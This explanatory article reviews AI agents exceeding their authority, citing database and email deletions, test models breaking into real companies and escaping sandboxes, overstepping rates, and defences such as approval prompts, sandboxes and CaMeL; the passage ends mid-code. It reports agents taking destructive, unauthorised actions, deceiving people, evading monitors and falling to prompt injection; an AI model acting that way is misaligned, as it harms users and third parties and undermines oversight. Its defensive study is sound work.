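In 2026, agents deleted a company's live database, trashed more than 200 of a researcher's emails and broke into the computers of real companies, although no attacker had planted instructions for them. Each was working on a task someone had legitimately given it. Agents behave similarly in controlled tests. In a study from October 2026, they did something their user had not authorised in about one run in five.

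### Three causes, and the access they all need

An agent can follow every instruction and still act on a mistaken belief about its situation, like the email assistant that checked the calendar for the wrong year.

An agent can also misread or lose an instruction, for example when a summary of its context leaves out the user's request to see a reply before the agent sends it.

Sometimes an agent knowingly goes beyond what the user permitted because the limit keeps it from finishing the task. Suppose the agent can't tell from the mailbox when Marta Lind is free, but it finds a colleague's password in an old note. If it logs in to the colleague's mailbox, it may do so with all its facts right and every instruction still in its context. It is hard to prove that a language model knew it was breaking a limit. The best evidence is usually that the limit was in its context or that its written reasoning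 mentions the limit.

These errors do damage only if the agent has access that lets them take effect, so the same bad decision can be harmless in one product and very damaging in another. If an assistant with read-only tools gets the year wrong, it displays a wrong answer, which the user may notice. An agent that never comes across the colleague's password can't use it.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

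PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the company lost its database on a Friday afternoon. The AI Incident Database dates the loss to 24 April 2026. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes.

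The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway. This required a token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave permission to delete data. The agent sent a single command, which within nine seconds had deleted the production database that PocketOS's customers relied on.

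When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. It added that nobody had asked it to delete anything. The incident therefore combined a mistaken belief with an action nobody had permitted. The agent also cited a rule against destructive commands, but the rule as quoted covers only git, a program for managing versions of code, and a literal reader could conclude that it didn't apply to storage. A model composes such a confession afterwards from the text in its context, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, and the record of what the agent did is much better evidence.

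Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used Railway's API, the interface for programs, which deleted the volume at once. Crane complains that every Railway token gave full control. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the website didn't make it obvious which one to pick. On either account, the agent had far more access than a job in staging required.

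At first, Crane could restore only a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day reconstructing the missing data from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest. It eventually restored everything from its disaster backups. According to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*, this took less than an hour once Railway's chief executive stepped in. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.

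PocketOS was lucky that its agent deleted a whole volume rather than just the data inside the database. In the Railway support forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had accidentally deleted data inside a database asked for the same rescue. The customer was told that the two cases were very different, because Railway had a snapshot to protect against the loss of a whole volume. If PocketOS's agent had only emptied the database, the company might have lost three months of bookings for good.

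### An inbox cleared after weeks of good results

Summer Yue directs research on "superintelligence alignment and safety" at Meta (Fortune, 2026). In February 2026, she connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her main email account. She told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails.

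Yue saw it happening but couldn't stop it from her phone. In a screenshot from her post, which Willison reproduces, she asks the agent what it is doing while it keeps running commands. One is annotated "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a list to keep. She ran to the computer hosting the agent and shut down its processes, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Shutting down the program ends the loop whatever the model would have done next, while a chat message asking the agent to stop is only more text for the model to act on.

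The likely cause is compaction. The inbox was large enough to fill the context, and the summary that replaced the older text apparently left out the instruction to wait. Wang and colleagues based their compaction experiment on this incident. Their result makes the explanation plausible but can't confirm what happened in Yue's inbox.

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This seems to contradict the explanation, but the model could have given this answer even if the summary had lost the instruction, because Yue's question mentioned it.

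The same setup had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but that inbox may never have filled the context, in which case the test couldn't have revealed the problem. The agent had permission to delete mail throughout, and its only instruction to wait was one sentence in its context. Yue could probably have recovered most of the messages, because Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days.

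### Security tests that reached real companies

Anthropic regularly tests how well its models can break into computers. In an exercise called capture the flag, the model has to get into a fictional company's machine and find a piece of secret text. Anthropic runs these tests without the safeguards that would normally block such work, so the environment needs to be sealed. In some exercises built by an outside company, Irregular, the model had no internet access according to its prompt, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

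Anthropic describes four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026):

| Model | What happened in the exercise | What the model did to real systems | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document mentioned a software package that nobody had yet published | Published a malicious package under that name, which 15 outside systems installed, then used one company's leaked credentials to enter its database | The session timed out |
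| An internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically | Broke into neighbouring machines and cloud accounts | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The model couldn't find the secret text, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
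| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Took control of a stranger's machine and read one person's private information | The run used up its token budget |

None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and nobody was watching closely enough to intervene. The public registry PyPI removed the malicious package within about an hour. The affected companies can change stolen passwords, but they can't undo the copying of their data. In July, Anthropic reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

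The models had been told they were offline, so a mistaken belief seems to explain all this. Anthropic took roughly that view in July, when *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. Anthropic changed its assessment in September, after its researchers had read the models' written reasoning more closely and examined their internal activity. The researchers had also run experiments in which they restarted a model partway through its run with altered text in the context.

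The results for Mythos 5 are the most worrying. During the run, its reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of steps. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model the same tool results one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. The researchers also restarted the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, with and without added evidence of a real system. The added evidence raised the share of restarts in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without it.

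If the mistaken belief had caused the attack, weakening it should have made the attack less common. Mythos 5 stopped publishing the package by that route only when an unambiguous line stated that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of restarts. This is good evidence that the belief was not the whole cause, although each restart also contained the model's earlier steps, which may have made it more likely to continue.

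Another experiment tested how long an instruction remains effective. A reminder to leave all other systems alone stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of restarts when it was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after it. Unlike the instruction in Yue's case, which had probably disappeared, the reminder was still in the context, but the model's own recent work outweighed it.

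Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it, and so wrongly believed it had permission to access the company's system. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but correcting the belief about permission did. A notice on the system forbidding access cut the share of restarts in which the model touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

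The internal research model's decision to stop was partly luck. When researchers restarted it from the moment it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. But when the instructions let it give up without penalty, it abandoned the task in every restart within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 also tried to quit eight times. So an agent needs a working way to report that a task is impossible.

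The open connection made these incidents possible, but a model can also overstep when its internet access is intentional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

### How often does this happen?

Incident reports like those about PocketOS and Yue's inbox are useful for learning how agents fail, but not for estimating how often, because nobody knows how many similar agents worked without trouble over the same period. People are also far more likely to post about an agent that deleted a database than about one that worked normally, and agents probably overstep in many smaller ways that nobody notices.

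Anthropic's review comes closer to giving a rate. Its first search covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six in which the model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. This search missed the Opus 4.6 case. A wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from training and testing, and found no further cases as severe. Such break-ins were evidently very rare, but most of those runs never put a model in a position to attack a real company, so the figures don't measure how a model behaves in that position or how often agents overstep in ordinary office work.

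Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured overstepping directly. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel, shopping and healthcare. For each task, they wrote down the user's instruction, the outcomes that count as completing it, and the actions it doesn't authorise. A run is out of authorisation if the agent takes at least one of those unauthorised actions, whether or not it completes the task or harms anyone.

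In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also posts confidential code in a reply from the user's account. The test environment deliberately doesn't block such actions, and the agent can always complete the task without them. The agent can also ask a simulated user, who answers questions and refuses any proposal that goes too far.

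The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software surrounding the model). Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The average for each model ranged from 15.4% to 23.7%. Among the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate at 10.5% and GLM 5.3 the highest at 26.6%, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. The harness also affected the rate. Averaged over both effort levels, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

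Models that performed better did not overstep less. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of the tasks, but GLM 5.3 overstepped far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The average rate of overstepping was also nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%).

For 87 pairs of tasks, the researchers compared a malicious instruction in the surroundings with an ordinary pressure, such as a vague request or conflicting permissions:

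| Model | Overstepped with a malicious instruction | Overstepped under ordinary pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.7% | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.5% | 21.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.9% | 28.7% |
| All four | 17.6% | 23.5% |

So protecting an agent from attackers would leave much of the overstepping in place. Attacks could still be the greater danger, because an attacker chooses the most damaging action, while an agent that oversteps on its own may only archive a few newsletters. About 37% of the oversteps in the whole study occurred in tasks where the forbidden action caused no direct harm to safety or privacy. The remaining oversteps, which occurred in roughly 12% of all runs, would have caused such harm outside the test.

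Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort and type of task. But asking may not have caused the difference, since some tasks may make the limits easier to recognise. The simulated user always answered and never approved a forbidden action, while real users may be away or agree without reading.

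Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. That rate applies only to tasks like those in the study, which the researchers built around situations where an agent had already gone wrong. Routine requests should cause fewer oversteps. But the study counts only actions listed beforehand, so it misses any other overstep, and its tasks had a five-minute limit. An agent that works for hours has more chances to go wrong, and more time for an early instruction to lose its effect.

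### Tests that tempt a model to go too far

Other tests give a model a task it can't complete honestly and record whether it breaks the rules. Anthropic based one on its own incidents. The model could complete the task only by going outside the systems it was permitted to use. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

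These rates are probably much higher than in normal use, because another model simulates the environment and tries to provoke misbehaviour. Before doing harm, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A separate test used ordinary programming work that a model couldn't finish without leaving its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to leave in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none, so the problem also occurs in models that haven't been told to hack anything.

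OpenAI developed a similar test after an incident of its own. In July 2026, it disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the new test uses the hardest tasks from the same set of hacking exercises and adds bait, in the form of surrounding security systems that the model could attack instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the results, along with those of other tests:

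| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the authorised target in very hard or impossible hacking tasks | 48.2% | 0% |
| Misbehaviour in computer-use tasks selected to provoke it | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| The same computer-use tasks, with an automatic review of actions | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.29% | 0% |

OpenAI ran the hacking test without the safeguards that protect its public products. In its earlier account, OpenAI reported 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a version of the test whose prompt told the model to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). The model's results range from 0.29% to 56% depending on the test, so no single figure describes how often it oversteps.

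GPT-6 Astra's zero in the hacking test is a large improvement, but OpenAI had trained the model with that incident in mind, and the computer-use result shows that it can still misbehave in other situations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. For a company that wants to use the model for ordinary programming, this result is probably a better guide than the zero, because the test is closer to everyday work. Some flags may be false alarms. But OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, so a monitor that relies on this reasoning could miss some of what the model does.

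## Do approval prompts, limited permissions and sandboxes prevent the harm?

All three safeguards prevent some harm. They act on an agent's individual actions, whether a harmful action results from an attack, a mistaken belief or a lost instruction. An approval prompt requires the user to permit an action before it runs, limited permissions rule out some actions, and a sandbox restricts which files and networks an action can reach. Prompts are the least dependable because people soon stop reading them, and no safeguard can take back an email after it is sent.

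### What an approval prompt has to show

Most applications require approval for only some actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which the agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files in the project folder, because the user can review those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go through a check first. In the email assistant, only send_mail would trigger a prompt.

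To judge the email to Marta Lind, the user needs to see the full address, the full text, any attachments, and a reminder that the email can't be unsent. The application should also show Friday's appointments as the calendar returned them.

Many approval prompts give users little information about the action they are approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products ask only "Allow this action?", and most current prompts show a raw command on a single line. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found uninformative prompts in 31 of them. For instance, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code that file contains. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues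 (2026) recommend in *Let the Agent Do It?* that prompts make it clearer whether an action is reversible.

An approval should cover only the action shown on the screen. If the application records only that the user approved send_mail, the agent could change the address afterwards or send a second message. Stevens (2026), in *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do*, describes a customer-service agent that avoids this with a hash, a short code that changes if the data used to compute it change. The application computes the hash from the employee, the task, the customer's ticket and the exact arguments, including the recipients. It checks all of these again before sending, so an altered email needs a new approval.

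An "always allow" button can give an agent broader permission than its task needs. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, Codex asks to replace one word in one file and offers not to ask again about "sed -i", a command that can rewrite any file the agent can reach. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may be tired of the prompts.

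### Do people read the prompts?

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they have something substantial to read.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt's text with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing prompts with an automatic check. Still, a rejection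 rate this low is strong evidence against relying on prompts for long coding sessions.

Research on older security warnings found the same decline. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans and found that visual processing of a warning dropped sharply after the second exposure. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones. The participants heeded permission warnings less and less, though the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

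Many people turn prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this (70%) than those who weren't (43%). Telling people about the risks may therefore not be enough.

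People do better with fewer prompts in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The 34 participants who had to approve each of the 18 actions blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the assigned tasks. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because seven of the 18 actions were out of bounds, and people have less reason to stay alert when they see one bad request among dozens of good ones.

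### One harmful action in a hundred

Suppose that an agent asks for approval 100 times and that one of the actions is harmful. A user who checks a prompt spends 20 seconds on it and recognises harm nine times out of ten:

| What the user does | Time spent checking | Chance of stopping the harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Checks all 100 prompts | 33 minutes | 90% |
| Checks 10 at random and approves the rest | 3 minutes | 9% |
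| Gets only the 10 riskiest prompts and checks them all | 3 minutes | 90%, if the harmful one is among them |

If this happened 100 times, the user who checks every prompt would let 10 harmful actions through, and the user who checks a tenth of them would let 91 through. Both would approve more than 99% of all prompts, so the approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully someone reads them.

The last row represents the usual reply to criticism of prompts, that applications should ask less often and only about actions that matter. The result then depends on how the application selects those actions. If its filter missed 17% of harmful actions, the user's chance of stopping one would fall to about 75% (0.83 × 0.9).

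The 17% comes from Anthropic's early tests of an automatic check that now replaces most approval prompts in Claude Code. A second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and blocks actions that look dangerous or that the user hasn't authorised. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the tool results, so a persuasive argument from the agent or an instruction hidden in an email can't reach it directly. The check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

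In the experiment with paid testers, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. That makes it a better default than prompts that people click through. It isn't clearly better than a person who reads every request, and Anthropic still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand.

Reducing the number of prompts doesn't help by itself. Yan let another group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but the share of unauthorised activity they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that was asked about every action. The size of the gap is uncertain because some participants in the rules group joined after random assignment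 had ended. Participants had approved most of the unauthorised actions that went ahead at a prompt, whereas a "never" rule would have blocked those actions without anyone having to notice them.

### Permissions that the application enforces

A developer could write "only reply to the person who sent the email" in the model's instructions. The model would usually comply, but 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied involved instructions that an agent ignored or lost from its context. The developer could instead have the application compare the address in each send_mail call with the original sender's and block the call if they differ. Nothing in the model's context, including hidden text in an email, can change that check.

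Without such rules, an agent that holds the user's full credentials can do whatever the user can. The mail server receives a valid credential whether or not the user wanted the request made, so it can't distinguish the two cases. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) relates this to the "confused deputy", an old security problem in which someone misleads a program into misusing authority it holds on another's behalf.

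Narrower credentials help, but the available ones are often still broad. Google lets an application request permission to read a user's Gmail without changing it, or to send mail without reading it. None of the listed permissions limits who can receive the mail, and the one for managing drafts also allows sending. A developer who wants an assistant that only writes drafts therefore has to block sending in the application and keep the credential where the agent can't access it. Narrower permissions do prevent an agent from permanently deleting mail without going through the trash, even if an attacker takes over the agent, because only the broadest permission allows this.

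*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a developer can apply least privilege, the principle of granting only the access a task requires. For the email assistant, they could look like this:

| Level | Narrow permission |
|---|---|
| Which tools exist | No tools for deleting mail or changing settings |
| Which step they suit | One reply, and only after the agent has read the calendar |
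| Which arguments | The reply goes to the original sender, with no copies or attachments |
| Which data come back | The calendar returns free and busy times without details |
| What another agent gets | An agent that looks up the supplier's availability can only read |

The simplest way to limit the arguments is to replace send_mail with a reply tool that has no address field. The user selects Lind's email, the model writes the text, and the application fills in Lind's address. An injected instruction then can't make the agent forward contracts to a stranger. But if the attacker controls Lind's account, the reply goes to the attacker, so it also matters how much private data the agent can read. Permissions also don't prevent mistakes in the reply, such as proposing a time when the user is busy.

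Limits also have to apply to the whole task. Wei and Xiong point out that two agents that each have permission to make one purchase will buy two items. If the user wants one reply sent, the application has to count replies across all the agents involved.

The main objection to narrow permissions is that nobody can predict everything a task will need. If Lind asks the user to copy in a colleague, the reply tool can't do it. Strict limits can also lead users to turn off protections that get in their way. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

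One answer is to let permissions change during a task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. At first the rules only allow a search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary on Slack, so a language model proposes new rules. Ordinary software then compares the tool calls that the old and new rules allow. A change that only removes calls takes effect immediately, while one that adds any call needs approval. If another email tricks the model into proposing a rule that allows sending mail to a stranger, the software detects the added call, and the approver can refuse it.

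On AgentDojo, a test of agents under prompt injection, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of rule changes needed approval. Attacks succeed much less often against today's models even without Progent, so the improvement would now be smaller. The approver still has to distinguish a legitimate extension of permissions from a malicious one, and both can originate in an email. But a person who gets only a few such requests can give each one more attention than they could give each of a hundred routine prompts.

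### Sandboxes and undo

A sandbox for a coding agent might allow changes only in the project folder and connections only to a few approved websites. A sandbox that hid the file containing the token or blocked connections to Railway would have stopped the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Zhong and colleagues examined 207 reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks, and 42% involved files outside the project, which a sandbox can protect.

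An agent in a sandbox can still delete the project it is working on, or leak a password the developer has put there. A strict sandbox also blocks legitimate work, such as tests that need files from elsewhere. Many coding agents then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some users turn the sandbox off. The developer has to choose the sandbox's boundary well, as with a filter on prompts.

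Damage inside the sandbox matters less if the user can undo it. Of the reports with a known outcome, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. Programmers often rely on Git to restore earlier versions of their files, but Git normally keeps its history in a folder that the agent can also delete. A backup is safer if the agent has no credentials to change or erase it.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Meanwhile, the agent works as if the changes had taken effect. After each command, it receives a list of the files that actually changed and can return to an earlier state. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and needed less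 input from the user. This answers much of the criticism of prompts, because the user reviews one set of actual changes at the end instead of guessing the effect of each command. Nobody can undo an agent's reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

An email can't be undone either. A sandbox that lets the assistant contact the mail server also lets it send the message, and restoring the user's computer from a backup would not remove the message from Lind's inbox. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests letting agents take tentative actions that the system reverses if the user later refuses permission. That could work for an entry in the user's own calendar, but the assistant needs permission before sending an email.

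Saving a message as a draft is the simplest way to make the assistant wait for the user. Stevens recommends that replies without customer data go out once an employee approves them, while replies with account data stay as drafts for an employee to send. Some users will send a draft without reading it, but no draft goes out unless they send it. An application could instead send each message automatically after ten minutes unless the user cancels it. That saves a click, but a user who is at lunch when the assistant proposes the wrong day won't cancel the message in time.

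## Which designs allow some tool use but stop outside text from choosing the actions?

Approval prompts, permissions and sandboxes deal with an action after the model has requested it. A developer can also build the product so that outside text can't influence which actions the model requests. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of doing this. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that could harm the system or its surroundings. The model's output shouldn't cause harm later either, for example through a link that sends private data to an attacker when the user clicks it.

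This approach doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study summarised by Willison in *Prompt injection*, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attack success rate exceeded 90% against most of them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while it depends on the current kind of language model, so they ask what useful work a more limited agent can do.

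### The action selector

In the action-selector pattern, the model translates the user's request into one or more tool calls from a fixed list. The application runs them but doesn't return the results to the model. For example, an assistant might respond to "When am I free on Thursday?" with a single call to read_calendar, and the application would show the appointments on the screen. Because the results go only to the screen, no model would read an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation.

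The action selector is the design most similar to the single call, since the model produces one output and no loop follows. A single call that drafts a reply satisfies the principle because the model has no way to act on Marta Lind's email, and an action selector satisfies it because the model chooses an action without reading the email. A product could offer both, with a button for drafting and a box for commands. But if one call contained Lind's email and also let the model request send_mail, her email could influence what the application sends, even without a loop.

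A chat application can easily mix tool results with the user's requests by accident. Suppose Thursday's appointments contain a hidden instruction, and the application resends them with the rest of the conversation when the user asks, "And Friday?" The hidden instruction is then in the model's context. The application therefore has to leave tool results out of what it resends.

The user may also paste in text that contains an attack. The developer can limit the damage by offering only harmless actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer-service chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the page for changing a password. In a stricter version, the application compares each message with a list of expected requests and runs a listed request only if the message matches it closely enough. An attacker might disguise a message to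 get a match, but every request on the list should be safe to run. This version rejects legitimate requests that the developer didn't foresee.

The main drawback is that the model can't use anything the tools find. It can't write "I'm free from 10:30 to 13:00", because it never receives the appointments. The developer could add a "propose free times" action, in which ordinary code finds the gaps in the calendar and puts them into a standard sentence, but would have to write code for each such task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that limiting a file-organising assistant to a fixed set of commands loses most of the benefit of a model that can search by meaning. The model can also still misunderstand the user, so the pattern works best with actions that are easy to notice and undo.

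### Plan then execute

In one design, the model writes the full list of tool calls before it reads any outside text, and the application then makes those calls. Suppose the user types "Tell Marta Lind when I'm free on Thursday". The model sees this request, the tool definitions and Lind's address from the user's contacts. It plans a call to read_calendar for 10 December and a call to send_mail with Lind as the recipient and the message left blank. After the first call, a model fills in the message from the appointments, and the application sends it.

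Suppose one of those appointments is a stranger's invitation with a hidden instruction to forward confidential emails. The attack fails because the plan contains no call to search_mail or read_mail and the recipient is already fixed. But the model that writes the message reads the invitation, so the instruction can still change the text. The message, sent from the user's real address, might tell Lind that the user is free at three, list everyone the user is meeting that day, or ask her to pay an invoice into a new account.

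Fixing an email's recipient gives no protection when the recipient is the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a request to reply to an email with the information the sender wants, based on the user's recent emails. A hidden instruction in the sender's email could make the assistant look for other sensitive information and encode it in the reply with characters that don't show on screen, so even a user who read the draft carefully could miss it.

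A plan also protects less if it sets the tools in advance but not their arguments. A file assistant might plan to use one command to find files and another to move them, but an injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Sometimes the plan has to leave an argument open. If the user asks an email assistant to tell "my regular collaborators" about a holiday, it has to identify them from the mailbox, and an attacker who writes often enough might be included.

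A fixed plan can't handle tasks in which one result determines the next step, such as trying other search words when the first search finds nothing. "Do whatever Lind asks in her email" can't be planned at all. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email assistant rarely needs to choose its steps on the basis of untrusted text. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, provide some evidence. They sorted the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, the test of agents under prompt injection, into three types:

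| Type of task | Email, calendar and files | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps, and no model has to read outside text | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Fixed steps, but a model has to read outside text | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Steps depend on outside text | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

A fixed sequence would therefore suit 95% of the office tasks but little more than half of the banking tasks, which often ask the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Real users' requests are probably vaguer than those in the test, so a fixed sequence may suit a smaller share of everyday email requests.

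### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

About half of the office tasks need a model to read outside text. In the map-reduce pattern, the application makes a separate model call for each document and restricts what each call can return. If the user asks which suppliers have written about Thursday, each call sees one email and can answer only yes or no. Ordinary code, or a model with tools, then works from the answers. An instruction hidden in one email can make that email's answer wrong but can't affect the other answers, so the attacker achieves little more than they could by sending an ordinary email about Thursday.

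This pattern can't pass a free-text summary to a model with tools, because the summary could carry the attacker's instructions. It also can't compare two emails within one call. The developer can allow more answers, such as "mornings", "afternoons" or "either", which would be enough to record when Lind is available.

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, is more flexible. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. When the privileged model requests Lind's email, the application stores the text and returns only a name, EMAIL_1. The privileged model then has the quarantined model draft a reply from EMAIL_1 and the calendar, and receives only the name DRAFT_1. It requests send_mail with DRAFT_1 as the message, and ordinary software inserts the text just before sending.

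An injection can still change the draft, and the draft can reveal anything the quarantined model was given. The attacker may also be able to choose the recipient. If the privileged model uses the quarantined model to find Lind's new address in the email, an attacker can supply a different address, and the privileged model will use it without seeing it. The privileged model also can't choose its actions based on the email's contents. If Lind asks for a floor plan as well as a time, it won't look for the floor plan.

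Context minimisation deals with attacks in the user's own message. Suppose the user pastes in a passage from a website and asks for related emails. The model first turns the message into search terms. The application then removes the message from the context before a model summarises the emails found by the search. A hidden instruction in the passage can affect the search terms but can't directly affect the summary. However, the model writing the summary can't follow a request such as "keep it short" unless the application passes that on separately. The emails can contain injections too, so the developer needs another pattern for those.

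### CaMeL: the plan as a program

In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes its plan as a program that can call tools and quarantined models. The best-known version is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. For the reply to Lind, the program might look like this:

```
mail = read_mail(newest message from Lind)
day  = read_calendar("2026-12-10")
text = quarantined_model("Propose a free time", mail, day)
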